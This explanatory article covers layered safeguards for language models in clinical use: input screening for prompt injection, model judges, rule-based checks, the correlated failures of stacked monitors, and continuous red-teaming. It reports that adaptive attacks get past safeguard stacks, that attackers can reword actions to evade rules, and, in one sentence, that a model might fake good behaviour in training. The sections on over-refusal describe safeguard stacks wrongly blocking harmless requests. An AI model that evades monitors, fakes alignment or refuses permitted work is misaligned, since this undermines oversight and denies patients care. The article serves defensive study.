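# Layered safety frameworks for language models in safety-critical use: adversarial testing, domain safeguards and ethical oversight

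## What is a layered safety framework for a language model?

A layered safety framework combines several safeguards around a language model with the testing and human oversight that keep those safeguards working. Researchers and regulators propose such frameworks for uses in which a wrong output can injure or kill someone, such as renewing a prescription or directing a robot around a care home. The idea comes from nuclear engineering. When engineers cannot fully trust any single protection, they put several in a row so that a later one may stop what an earlier one misses.

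### The model and the application around it

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on vast amounts of text to produce fluent text. *A systematic review of ethical considerations of large language models in healthcare* (Fareed, Fatima and colleagues, 2025) describes medical tasks that people now give these models, including drafting clinical notes, summarising records and answering patients. The models also produce "hallucinations", medical statements that are plausible but false. A large part of the problem is that these statements read as smoothly as true ones.

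After the first round of training, developers usually give the model safety training. In the most common method, people compare the model's answers, and further training makes it more likely to give the kind they prefer. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, call the resulting assurance statistical. Training makes bad answers rarer, but the examples cover only a small fraction of what users will type, and a heavily trained model may also refuse harmless requests. Written instructions have a similar weakness. A model told never to give dosing advice will usually comply, but there is no guarantee that it will.

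Patients and nurses usually reach the model through an application, which is software that adds the developer's instructions, fetches records, sends everything to the model and processes the text it returns. When the application also lets the model use tools, for instance to write to a medical record or send an order to a pharmacy, developers call the combined system an agent. An agent's mistake can take effect before anyone has read it. Most of the safeguards discussed below are part of the application, because a hospital or its supplier can usually change the application even when another company owns the model.

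A use is safety-critical when a wrong output or action can cause death, injury or serious damage. Whether a use is safety-critical depends almost entirely on the task, since the same model can write a birthday poem and a discharge medication list.

### From nuclear reactors to AI safety reports

Nuclear engineers adopted the principle of defence in depth in the 1960s and early 1970s, according to *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation* (Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud, 2017). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) still treats it as fundamental. Its *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024) explains that a plant needs multiple levels of protection, so that if people, organisations or equipment fail, another level corrects or compensates for the failure. NEI Magazine, a nuclear trade publication, lists the agency's five levels in order: preventing departures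 from normal running, detecting and controlling them, protecting the reactor core with safety systems, limiting an accident, and limiting the radiation that reaches people.

The image most people now associate with layered safety came from the psychologist James Reason. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces how he developed it. Reason began by collecting everyday slips, such as the time he put a spoonful of cat food in the teapot. Disasters in the 1980s, including Bhopal and Chernobyl, drew him towards studying organisations, because blaming the operator explained so little. He came to think of accidents as something like disease. Poor maintenance or inadequate training could remain in an organisation for years, as "resident pathogens", until they combined with other failures. In a pub in 1987, the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew a set of overlapping planes on a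 paper napkin and Reason added holes. Another colleague, Rob Lee, later suggested comparing the planes to slices of Swiss cheese.

*Human error* (Reason, 2000) presented the Swiss cheese model to doctors. It contrasts the person approach, which blames individuals for being careless or forgetful, with the "system approach", which looks at the conditions under which people work and builds defences against their errors. In the model, each slice of cheese is a barrier and each hole is a weakness in it. The holes open and close over time, and harm occurs when they briefly line up through every slice.

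The Swiss cheese model is simple enough that people think they agree about it when they don't. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, surveyed 85 healthcare-quality professionals who said they knew it well. On average, they gave the answer he considered right for 15.3 of 23 statements, compared with 11.5 expected from guessing. When asked how to make the system safer, 89% chose plugging a hole and only 32% chose adding a slice, although the purpose of defence in depth is to add barriers, which the slices represent. The respondents were volunteers and Perneger wrote the answer key himself, so the exact scores don't mean much, but the disagreement matters because writers on AI have adopted the same vocabulary.

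An international panel of experts used the Swiss cheese model in its *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) to argue that nobody should rely on a single line of defence. The panel's full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) added an analogy with infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing are each imperfect but together cut the risk substantially. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that developers are increasingly combining safety-trained models with input filters, output filters and other monitors, but that attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate.

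Reason's Swiss cheese model fits deliberate attacks less well than accidents. Its holes line up by chance, as Perneger notes, whereas someone who wants a language model to misbehave searches for weak points. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* acknowledges part of this problem, warning that defence in depth is unlikely to be enough on its own because it concentrates on accidents and malfunctions. There is still a more modest argument for layers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) prefers layering to a "unitary model", in which developers look for one extremely dependable technique, because no such technique exists. How much protection the extra layers add depends on whether they fail independently of one another.

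### What counts as a safeguard

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives a typical list of layers for AI: safety culture, red teaming, anomaly detection, information security and transparency. These are very different kinds of safeguard. An anomaly detector can halt a suspicious order, whereas a safety culture can't do so directly but makes it more likely that someone has kept the detector working.

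Here, a safeguard is a component that can stop or correct a particular harmful output or action while the system runs. Adversarial testing, often called red-teaming, means trying to make the system fail to find its weaknesses. In ethical oversight, an accountable body reviews whether anyone may use the system, and on what terms. Testers and ethics bodies find weaknesses, set limits and order repairs, but they don't stop particular outputs, so in Reason's model they inspect the layers of defence rather than form one.

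People can act as safeguards or exercise oversight. A doctor who rejects a drafted prescription is acting as a safeguard, while the same doctor exercises oversight when sitting on a monthly committee that rules that the system may not handle opioids. That ruling affects an opioid request only if someone has built a safeguard that enforces it, such as a list of permitted drugs. Developers do safety training in advance, but the trained model can refuse a request as it arrives, so the refusal counts as a safeguard. It is an unusual one because the component that refuses is also the component that makes the mistakes.

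A hospital might advertise five layers of protection: an output filter, a reviewing clinician, a red team, an ethics board and staff training. Only the filter and the clinician can stop a bad output before it reaches the patient. The other three may well determine how well those two work, but nobody can include them as factors when calculating how many bad outputs get through.

Safeguards are only one part of a layered framework. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) treats checks on a running system as one layer of broader governance, and points out that filtering alone usually can't make up for designers giving an agent too much access. Some protection belongs in the design. For example, an application that can't send orders to a pharmacy doesn't need a filter to catch bad ones. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) calls mechanisms "structural" if they hold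 whatever the model produces. It distinguishes these from preventive mechanisms, which screen inputs and actions beforehand, and detective mechanisms, which monitor during or after the event. A detective mechanism that only writes a log doesn't stop anything, but the log is useful to testers and auditors.

### One request, step by step

In this invented example, a patient with rheumatoid arthritis asks a clinic's app for a repeat prescription of methotrexate. A service in Utah already uses AI for prescription renewals. Patients with this condition take methotrexate once a week, and taking the same dose every day can kill them. The steps in the example follow designs that researchers propose.

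The input check comes first. The application confirms the patient's identity, then screens the message for hostile content, especially prompt injection, which is text that tries to override the developer's instructions. It should also screen any imported notes or documents, since an attacker can plant instructions there. Here it correctly finds nothing hostile, because the request is made in good faith.

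The model now drafts the order and a short reply to the patient, but it writes "once daily" where the record has "once weekly". Safety training does not help here because the request gave the model no reason to refuse.

The output check comes next. It is often a model judge, a language model that rates another model's output as safe or unsafe. The problems it catches depend on which ones its builders had in mind. Ramnauth and colleagues describe widely used moderation models that sort text into fixed categories such as self-harm, hate speech and sexual content. A polite message with the wrong dosing schedule fits none of these. A judge instructed to look for medication errors has a better chance of catching it, but can still make the mistakes language models make.

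The rule-based check is ordinary code with fixed conditions. It checks that the drug is on the permitted list, that the dose is below the maximum, and that the interval for methotrexate is at least a week. The order fails the last condition, so the application blocks it. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) calls checks of this type symbolic guardrails and contrasts them with neural ones, which rely on a trained model. Because a language model's behaviour is probabilistic, training can make a forbidden action less frequent but can't rule it out, whereas a symbolic guardrail can, for the specific class of requirement it enforces. The interval rule will therefore catch every daily methotrexate order that arrives with the interval filled in correctly, but nothing else.

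In a second case, the model gets the schedule right, but a blood test from last week shows that the patient's kidneys are failing, which makes even the weekly dose dangerous. Nobody has written a rule about kidneys, so the order passes every automatic check. The last step is human review, in which the application passes the case to a clinician (engineers call this escalation). Nothing goes to the pharmacy without the clinician's approval, though the clinician may also miss the blood test. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends such approval gates for irreversible actions. It notes that they cost money and slow the service down, and that stricter policies in general block some harmless requests along with the harmful ones.

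Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that one very good check cannot replace a series of checks for agents, because the information needed to judge an action arrives at different times. In their example, a caregiver sends a robot to look in on three residents. Before the robot moves, a check can reject a plan that takes an active camera through a bathroom. Finding out that Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure requires current information about the building, and a check can tell whether the robot is moving safely only while it moves. Similarly, an input check on a prescription runs before there is a draft to inspect.

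This is an argument, and its authors haven't tested the architecture. An obvious objection is that a single component could watch all three stages. They answer that such a component would contain the same three stages internally. That seems right, but it makes the claim partly about how to count layers. The claim is still useful because something has to check at each stage, whatever it is called.

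The testers, the programmer and the committee will never see this patient's methotrexate request, but their earlier work may have determined its outcome. Months earlier, a tester may have noticed that the model confuses daily and weekly schedules, and a programmer may have written the rule as a result. The committee may have decided that methotrexate always needs a clinician's signature.

### Three published proposals

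Several groups have published designs for a whole layered framework. Fareed and colleagues drew a provisional ethical framework with four layers from 27 healthcare studies. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a four-stage security workflow for health systems. *Swiss Cheese Model for AI Safety* (Shamsujjoha, Lu and colleagues, 2024) offers a reference architecture (a general plan that builders adapt) for agents in any field.

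| | Fareed and colleagues | Goh and colleagues | Shamsujjoha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on single outputs | Clinician review | User login and request limits; input screening; authorisation of tool use and output filtering; clinician approval of high-impact actions | Checks on prompts, intermediate results and final results, and on goals, plans, memory, tools and other parts of the agent; human approval |
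| Design measures and processes around them | Law and ethics guidelines; bias audits; privacy-protecting training; informed consent; design workshops; audit trails; red-teaming | Vetting of data and model before use; repeated adversarial testing; log review; governance committees | Continuous monitoring and recording of what the agent and its safeguards do |
| Combination tested? | No, only proposed | No, only proposed | No, only proposed |

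The three frameworks use the word "layer" to mean quite different things. If a hospital adopted the framework of Fareed and colleagues exactly as they list it, the clinician would be the only safeguard against the daily methotrexate order. Their "technical safeguards" are mostly ways to make a model fairer and more private before it is deployed. This emphasis reflects the literature they reviewed, in which bias and fairness was the most frequent main concern (7 of the 27 studies) and only nine studies explicitly referred to any legal or ethical framework. They present their framework as a roadmap for later empirical validation.

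Goh and colleagues come much closer to the sequence in the prescription example, and they are unusually clear about who does what. Developers screen inputs, hospital security staff control access, governance committees define what the system may do, and clinicians approve consequential actions. But they designed the workflow to stop attackers. Its authorisation gate checks whether an action is within the model's permitted scope, and in an app built to renew prescriptions, a renewal with the wrong interval is within scope. So here too the honest mistake would probably reach the clinician, unless the hospital added its own dosing rules. Goh and colleagues call the framework conceptual and say it needs validation in real health care settings.

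The architecture from Shamsujjoha and colleagues has the widest choice of safeguards. They drew on 32 studies to list thirteen actions a safeguard can take, including blocking, filtering, retrying, isolating a suspect component and calling in a human. A dosing rule would fit easily as a check on the agent's plan or final result. They don't specify which safeguards a clinic should install, and they accept that healthcare systems may need specific adaptations. They also say that the combined layers make a robust defence because one layer often covers the gaps in another. They give no measurements to support this, and they say that validating the architecture in operation is outside the scope of their paper.

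## How much protection does each added safeguard give?

Engineers usually justify a second safeguard by multiplying miss rates, where a safeguard's miss rate is the share of harmful cases it lets through. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of dangerous prescriptions. If the second check works as well on the prescriptions the first one missed as on the others, the joint miss rate, meaning the share of harmful cases that gets past every safeguard, is 1%. A third check of the same quality would reduce it to 0.1%.

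Several mediocre safeguards can together give strong protection if they rarely all fail at once. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, by Leonard Dung and Florian Mai, compares one technique that fails 1% of the time with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, they all fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail together, the combined failure rate stays at 10% and the single technique is the better choice. Real safeguards usually fall between these extremes.

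### The exact formula for two safeguards

Suppose two safeguards examine the same inputs, and that the first misses a share p₁ of the harmful ones and the second a share p₂. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact result:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the multiplication, and the second corrects it for overlap. φ (phi) is the ordinary correlation between the two safeguards' results on the same harmful cases, with each miss recorded as 1 and each catch as 0. When φ is 0, a miss by one safeguard gives no information about whether the other also missed, and when it is 1, they miss exactly the same cases. When φ is negative, they tend to miss different cases, so the pair does better than multiplication predicts.

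The square root comes from the definition of correlation, which is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. A column of 0s and 1s with average p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Multiplying φ by both standard deviations therefore gives the covariance, which equals the true joint rate minus the product of the two individual rates.

If two checks each miss 10% of cases, multiplication predicts that both will miss 1%. A correlation (φ) of 0.1 between their misses raises that joint miss rate to 1.9%, and a φ of 0.4 raises it to 4.6%. The same correlation causes a larger proportional increase when the checks are better. If each check misses only 1%, multiplication predicts a joint miss rate of 0.01%, but a φ of 0.1 raises it to about 0.11%, roughly eleven times as high. A hospital with two excellent checks therefore needs to know more about how their misses overlap than a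 hospital with two poor ones.

### Two judges, or a judge and a set of rules

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this overlap on 1,119 labelled actions of the kind a software agent might propose, such as deleting a database or publishing a password. The 560 harmful actions were labelled "block". Yang tested every action with a rule-based check of 174 text patterns and with four model judges, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. The judges saw each action without its human-written description, because 126 of the 560 harmful actions had descriptions containing a word that gave the answer away. The actions threaten computer systems rather than patients, but the same arithmetic applies to safeguards that protect patients.

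| Pair | Miss rates alone | Joint miss rate predicted by multiplication | Joint miss rate observed | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based check and a model judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% (about 8 cases) | 1.3% (7 cases) | 2.06 |
| Two model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% (about 6 cases) | 5.2% (29 cases) | 1.32 |

Used alone, the rule-based check was slightly worse than either judge, but replacing one of the two judges with it cut the number of cases that both checks missed from 29 to 7.

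The last column is Yang's "multiplication-equivalent layers", the number of independent safeguards of average quality that would produce the observed joint miss rate. The average here is the geometric mean, g, which for two safeguards is √(p₁p₂). If n independent safeguards each miss a share g, together they miss gⁿ. Setting gⁿ equal to the observed joint rate and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

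For the two judges, g is 0.105 and the joint rate is 0.052, so n is −2.96 divided by −2.25, or 1.32. Together they therefore gave about as much protection as one and a third independent judges. For the rule-based check with a judge, g is 0.119 and the joint rate is 0.0125, so n is −4.38 divided by −2.13, or 2.06. This is slightly above 2 because there was one fewer joint miss than predicted, which could easily be luck.

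The other pairs followed the same pattern. On a stricter count, which treats cases that a judge escalates to a human as missed, any two judges gave between 1.22 and 1.44 equivalent layers, while the rule-based check with any one judge gave between 1.86 and 2.09. All four judges together gave 1.65 and still missed 19 harmful actions in common, whereas the rule-based check and a single judge missed between 7 and 14, depending on the judge. Using judges from different developers hardly helped either. When Yang added a judge from a third developer, DeepSeek, pairing it with the other judges gave between 1.26 and 1.34 equivalent layers, about the same as two judges from one developer.

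Yang doesn't claim that the rules and the judges are independent. A test could not establish independence, largely because there were too few joint misses to rule out a modest correlation. The rules also had an advantage because their developers had tuned them on one of the three collections of test actions and patched them after failures on a second. On the third collection, which covered cloud systems that the rules did not target, the rule-based check missed 46 of 87 harmful actions. On a fourth collection, from another research team, every safeguard missed most of the harmful cases, and the rule-and-judge pairs were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

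None of these measurements included an attacker who adapted to the safeguards. Someone who knows the rules can word an action to avoid matching any of them, so a result near two equivalent layers gives no assurance against a deliberate attack.

### Why accuracy alone is a poor guide

Yang tested whether a safeguard's miss rate predicts how many more harmful actions are caught when it is added to three judges. On the stricter count, the rule-based check missed 13.9% of harmful actions when used alone, and the judges missed 13.3% on average. But adding the rule-based check produced 86 extra catches, while adding a fourth judge produced 22. Yang summed these catches over the four possible sets of three judges, so one harmful action can count more than once.

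Yang then added a set of cloud-security rules to the rule-based check. The check's own miss rate, the usual measure, fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the number of extra catches stayed at 86. All four judges had already caught almost everything the new rules caught. Similarly, a programmer could add rules for prescription dosing errors that the judge already catches, and the rule-based check would score better without making patients safer. A crude blocklist of 50 patterns, by contrast, missed 85.7% of harmful actions on its own but still made nine extra catches.

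A safeguard that catches almost nothing is of little use, even if its mistakes differ from those of the other safeguards. A buyer needs to know how much a new safeguard catches of what the existing ones miss, and the only way to find out is to test them together.

The miss rates themselves were unstable. In 50 of 112 batches, the provider supplied a different version of a judge from the one Yang had requested, and in 36 of those only a field in the technical record of each call showed the substitution. When Yang repeated the work with the versions fixed, an older version of another judge missed 21 harmful actions, whereas its successor had missed 95, though the way of delivering the tasks had also changed. The gap between the two kinds of pair remained in the repeat, where two judges gave between 1.20 and 1.37 equivalent layers and the rule-based check with a judge gave between 1.88 and 2.18.

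### Does an escalation count as a catch?

A judge can escalate uncertain cases to a person. One of Yang's judges did this for 47 of the 560 harmful actions, far more often than the others. It missed 1.4% of harmful actions if escalations count as catches, easily the best result of the four judges. Its miss rate rises to an ordinary 9.8% if escalations count as misses because nothing has yet stopped the action.

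Counting escalations as stops changed five of Yang's conclusions, each time in favour of the judge that escalated most. For example, adding this judge to the other three seemed to stop 21 more harmful actions, but 8 of those were only escalated. The table above counts escalations as stops. If they are excluded, the number of harmful actions that the two judges both miss rises from 29 to 35, while the number for the rule-based check and its judge stays at 7.

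Neither count is right in general, because human reviewers also miss things. If reviewers wrongly approved half of the 47 escalated actions, the judge's real miss rate would be about 5.6%. Yang's experiment had no human reviewers, so Yang reports both counts. A supplier who quotes a miss rate should at least say which count it uses, because a clinic with nobody to review escalated cases at night gets the higher rate.

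### Why separately built safeguards fail together

Safeguards built separately can still fail together because some inputs are hard for all of them. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, traces this explanation to work on software reliability by Eckhardt and Lee in the 1980s. Suppose half of all dangerous prescriptions are easy to spot and each of two checks misses 1% of them, while the other half are subtle and each check misses 19%. Each check misses 10% overall, so multiplying these rates gives a joint miss rate of 1%. But if the checks fail independently within each group, the actual joint rate is the average of 1% squared and 19% squared, or about 1.8%, and nearly all of the joint misses are subtle cases.

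In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence with 27 programs written separately to one specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ghanem argues that the problem is worse with language models, because they are trained on much of the same public text and so may treat the same things as normal. He also cites Goel and colleagues, who found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. If that trend continues, upgrading both judges could lower each one's miss rate but increase the overlap between their misses.

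Ghanem therefore considers "different vendor" a weak sign of independence. Two companies' models may have different safety training but overlapping training data, and a hospital may connect both to the same patient records. He expects more from checks that work differently, such as fixed rules or mathematical proofs, for the types of error they cover. Yang's results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Shared difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on how Yang tried to separate it from other causes.

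Reliability engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause makes several safeguards fail together. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, collects definitions from nuclear power, spaceflight and industrial control, all of which are based on a shared cause or event. In the prescription example, the medical record is an obvious candidate for a shared cause. If it says that the patient takes methotrexate for a condition she doesn't have, the model bases its draft on that error, the judge checks the draft against the same error, and the clinician reads it on the screen.

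*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* applies similar reasoning to methods for making a model behave well in the first place. Dung and Mai compare seven such methods with seven conditions that might defeat them. The three methods that train a model on ratings or similar feedback share five weaknesses. For instance, all three could fail if a model learned to fake good behaviour during training, or if its answers became as hard to check as to produce. Two other methods, having models debate each other before a human judge and altering a model's internal activity directly, clearly share only one weakness in the paper's table, which is that a model may carry its training over to new situations in dangerous ways.

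Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a method with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one with common weaknesses. They call their analysis exploratory, and they based their table on argument without measuring any correlations. But their advice agrees with Yang's findings on safeguards for running systems.

### What engineers require before they multiply

Chemical plants have faced this problem for longer. Their engineers use layer of protection analysis, which Kazarians and Busby describe in *Use of Simplified Risk Assessment Methodology in the Process Industry* as a simplified way to estimate risk and identify improvements. The engineer starts with how often something goes wrong and multiplies by the chance that each protection fails. Suppose a cooling pump breaks down once in ten years, the operator fails to respond to the alarm one time in ten, and the relief valve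 sticks one time in a hundred. The estimated rate is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 explosions a year, or one in 10,000 years. The engineer compares this with the plant's target and adds protection if the estimated rate is too high. The result shouldn't be taken too literally, since the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Guidelines for Enabling Conditions and Conditional Modifiers in Layers of Protection Analysis* calls it an order-of-magnitude estimate.

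Multiplying the safeguards' failure probabilities is reliable only if each safeguard qualifies as an independent protection layer. Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, says this requires a safeguard to be effective, independent and auditable. Independence is the key criterion, meaning that the safeguard must work regardless of what started the accident. A safeguard may qualify for one hazard but not for another, and Primatech warns that engineers often get this wrong.

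In the methotrexate app, for example, the weekly-dose rule could qualify against a daily order, but not against an order that is dangerous because the patient's kidneys are failing. A model judge from the same family as the model that drafted the order would have difficulty qualifying at all, because whatever led the first model to write "once daily" may also lead the second to accept it.

The method is also hard to apply to human safeguards. Britain's workplace-safety regulator, HSE (2016), notes that an operator often runs the process as well as protecting it, and that it is hard to show that the two tasks are independent. An operator who responds to an alarm may be relying on the same sensor as the control system that failed. Similarly, a clinician who sees only the model's summary of a record can't independently check that summary. HSE also warns that the method suits complex systems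 poorly and that its assumptions don't hold when dependent failures are significant.

Engineers use a beta factor, the fraction of failures that come from a shared cause, to account for identical parts failing together. If two sensors each fail 1% of the time, multiplying the rates gives a joint failure rate of 0.01%. With a beta of 10%, a shared cause disables both sensors 0.1% of the time, ten times the original estimate. exida's *The importance of considering common cause with redundant systems* reports that the international standard IEC 61508 gives beta ranges of 0.5% to 5% for programmable electronics and 1% to 10% for field equipment. exida, which sells safety software, warns that leaving beta out overstates the reduction in risk.

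Fitting the same simple model to Yang's two judges gives a beta of about 46%. The comparison is loose, because sensors fail by breaking down while judges fail by misreading, but it suggests that an engineer who treated two judges like two pressure sensors would greatly overestimate their combined protection. Engineers also have more data to work from. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, derived beta factors from operating experience in the petroleum industry, whereas Yang found only one earlier study that had measured correlated failures in a stack of language-model safeguards.

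### What happens when someone attacks the stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed conducted that earlier study and have since revised it. They put seven safeguards around an open model, tried to get 100 harmful requests past them, and repeated the work three times. Their attacks adapted to each safeguard, unlike those in Yang's experiment. They also found that researchers easily confuse three different quantities.

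One measure is whether the same harmful requests can succeed against each safeguard when the attacker may reword them every time. A second is whether two safeguards miss the same input, which the formula for the joint miss rate requires. A request can succeed against both safeguards even if they never miss the same input. Suppose an attacker finds one wording that passes safeguard A and another that passes safeguard B. A might still catch the second wording and B the first, so neither wording would get past the pair. A third measure is how often an attacker defeats the assembled system. A hospital needs this third measure, which can't be derived from the other two because one safeguard may change the input the next one receives.

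Alotaibi and Ahmed's main result is that they couldn't attribute any of the overlap in failures to a particular pairing of safeguards. They ran the same attack several times against the model with no safeguards, and the runs tended to succeed on the same requests, with an average correlation of 0.62. The overlap between two safeguards has to exceed that benchmark before it can be attributed to the safeguards. One of the seven safeguards, a model judge, blocked nearly everything, so its correlations are uninformative. Among the fifteen pairs without it, correlations ran from 0.49 to 0.65. The highest was only 0.026 above the benchmark, while the three estimates of the benchmark differed from one another by up to 0.094. Much of the overlap came from the requests, since some were easier to get the model to answer than others. The safeguards were still not independent, because they often failed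 together.

For the second quantity, Alotaibi and Ahmed sent the same 800 inputs through every safeguard. Two safeguards had a correlation of exactly 1, but only because neither blocked any inputs. A correlation is informative only if the safeguards have some effect, and Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend always including the unprotected model in such a comparison.

The combined safeguards blocked fewer attacks than their separate results predicted. Without the model judge, six safeguards together let 57% of the attacks succeed. The predicted rate was 47%, the share of requests that had beaten every one of the six when each was used alone. The best of the six let 65% through on its own, so adding the other five lowered the success rate by 8 percentage points, less than half the predicted 18. None of the four pairs tested this way did better than its stronger member alone.

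Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between predicted and measured protection to interactions between the safeguards, but chance probably explains part of it. One pair of safeguards let through 72% of attacks, close to the 74% for the unprotected model, but the predicted figure was 65%. Separate runs of an attack succeed on somewhat different requests, so counting only the requests that succeed every time gives too low a figure even when the safeguards do nothing. Whatever the cause, a developer who combines separate test results will overestimate the protection.

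All these percentages depend on the attacker. The model judge let 3% of attacks through in the main experiment and 19% when Alotaibi and Ahmed used a different type of attack, although the second type made far fewer attempts. The models were also small and old, both from 2023. The main one was Vicuna-7B, and the other was the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Attacks on Llama 2 succeeded too rarely to give a usable benchmark. The study covered only single messages, and an imperfectly reliable automated grader decided most of the outcomes. None of the seven safeguards was a set of written rules about permitted actions, so the study doesn't show how Yang's most successful combination would do against a determined attacker.

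### False alarms add up too

A safeguard's false-alarm rate is the share of harmless requests it blocks. In a stack where any safeguard can block a request, a harmless request has to pass all of them. If three independent checks each have a false-alarm rate of 5%, the share of harmless requests that gets through is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 85.7%, and the stack blocks the other 14.3%. At a clinic that handles 1,000 safe renewals a day, the stack would wrongly block about 143 of them.

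Overlap is useful here because if the three checks raised false alarms on exactly the same requests, the stack would block only 5% of harmless requests. The designer therefore faces a trade-off, since a safeguard that reacts to different features than the others do may catch more harmful cases but also block harmless ones that the others would have allowed.

Alotaibi and Ahmed found that combining safeguards led to more refusals of harmless requests than separate tests predicted. Of 100 harmless requests, the unprotected model refused 8. When they tested seven safeguards separately, 60 of the requests were refused with at least one of them. Independent refusals at the same rates would have reached about 81, suggesting that the safeguards often led to refusals of the same requests. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Some of the safeguards change the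 model's instructions and others change the wording of the request, and together they produced refusals that neither kind produced separately. On a second set of 400 harmless requests, the full stack refused 398.

No clinic could run a service with that many false alarms. The figures come from a small model that is easily pushed into refusing, and a better system would surely do better. But they show that developers have to measure false alarms on the assembled stack as well. False alarm rates can also change without warning. When Yang collected one judge's verdicts again under different conditions, with the same recorded model version, its false alarms rose from 6 to 76 out of 379 harmless actions.

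### Is a correlated safeguard worth adding?

Correlated safeguards can still add protection. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a second safeguard reduces the joint miss rate whenever it blocks anything that the first lets through. The reduction is p₁ multiplied by the share of the first safeguard's misses that the second one catches. Yang's two judges overlapped heavily, but adding the second still cut the misses from 59 to 29. Halving the number of dangerous actions is a real gain, though smaller than the reduction of nearly 90% predicted by multiplying the miss rates.

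Whether the second judge is worth adding depends on how rare harmful cases are. In Yang's data, it caught 30 more of the 560 harmful actions and raised false alarms on 18 of the 379 harmless ones. If a service with the same rates received 10,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, the second judge would stop about 0.5 more harmful requests on average and wrongly delay as many as 474 harmless ones. That may be acceptable if the harm is a fatal overdose and the delay is a ten-minute wait for a pharmacist, but it is much harder to justify if the delayed patients need their medicine that night.

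## How does continuous adversarial testing work, and what has it found?

Miss rates and false-alarm rates come from tests, and test results can go out of date. In continuous adversarial testing, testers repeat the tests for as long as the system is in use and after every change. A hospital needs this because its application can start behaving differently even when nobody at the hospital has changed it.

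### From a list of hazards to a permanent test

Testers begin by listing hazards. For the clinic's prescription app, these would include a wrong dose, a wrong interval, a drug that the patient's other illnesses make dangerous, and the release of one patient's record to another. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) describes the list that GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, drew up for its own chatbots. It covers three broad harms: undesirable content such as hate speech, specialised advice that a user might wrongly rely on, and political content that would make the public service look partisan. The tests also depend on what the application is for. GovTech would not test a biology-teaching chatbot for medical advice, because its users expect it to discuss medicine.

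In a hospital, clinicians have to do much of this work because they know which mistakes injure people. *The PIEE Cycle* (Trabilsy, Prabha and colleagues, 2025) offers a procedure for clinical teams with no background in AI. PIEE stands for planning and preparation, information gathering and prompt generation, execution, and evaluation. The team starts with a particular clinical problem. For example, a children's emergency department might want to know whether a model can judge how urgently a feverish baby needs care, since a delay could be fatal.

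Next, the testers need cases. GovTech collected 1,600 basic prompts and used templates to turn them into 33,600 harder ones, 21 for each original. Templates produce many prompts with little effort, but all 33,600 are variations on the same 1,600 ideas. A test agent, a language model instructed to find failures, can read each answer and use it to choose the next case. For the prescription app, it might start with an ordinary methotrexate renewal, then add an unrelated complaint, then try another clinic's record with the dosing interval missing.

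The testers run these cases on the whole application. GovTech sends inputs to each application and examines only the outputs, as a user would. Goh, Khoo and colleagues cite research in which models became less safe after developers connected them to a document search or slightly changed their instructions. A good result for the model alone is therefore weak evidence that the application is safe. The application's safeguards can also give less protection together than separate tests predict.

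Someone then has to decide which outputs are failures. GovTech often counts a refusal as a safe answer, which makes sense for a chatbot that should avoid certain subjects. That would be a poor measure for the prescription app, because a patient who needs methotrexate is no safer if the app refuses every request. The test set therefore needs safe renewals as well as dangerous ones. Ordinary code can check an order by comparing the drug, dose and interval with the correct ones, but free text usually goes to a model judge because 33,600 answers are too many for people to read.

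Experts should check a sample of the judge model's decisions. In *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (Feier, Kocaman and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 scored the answers of 11 models to 690 medical scenarios, and human reviewers checked 760 of the scores, including all the high-risk ones. Most of their corrections concerned dangerous situations such as suicidal thoughts, chest pain and drug interactions. GPT-5 tended to give too much credit to sympathetic answers that left out a necessary safety step.

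Once the experts confirm a failure, developers fix its cause, perhaps by rewriting an instruction or adding a rule on dosing intervals. The team adds the failed case to a permanent collection and reruns the whole collection after every later change, because a fix can cause new problems in unrelated cases. For example, an interval rule that treats a blank field as "daily" would block safe orders from any clinic that leaves the field blank.

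A new model version, an edited prompt, an updated drug list or a new group of patients should restart the cycle. GovTech is building its tests into its developers' software release process so that teams don't have to remember to run them. PIEE also includes retesting as threats, models and clinical guidelines change.

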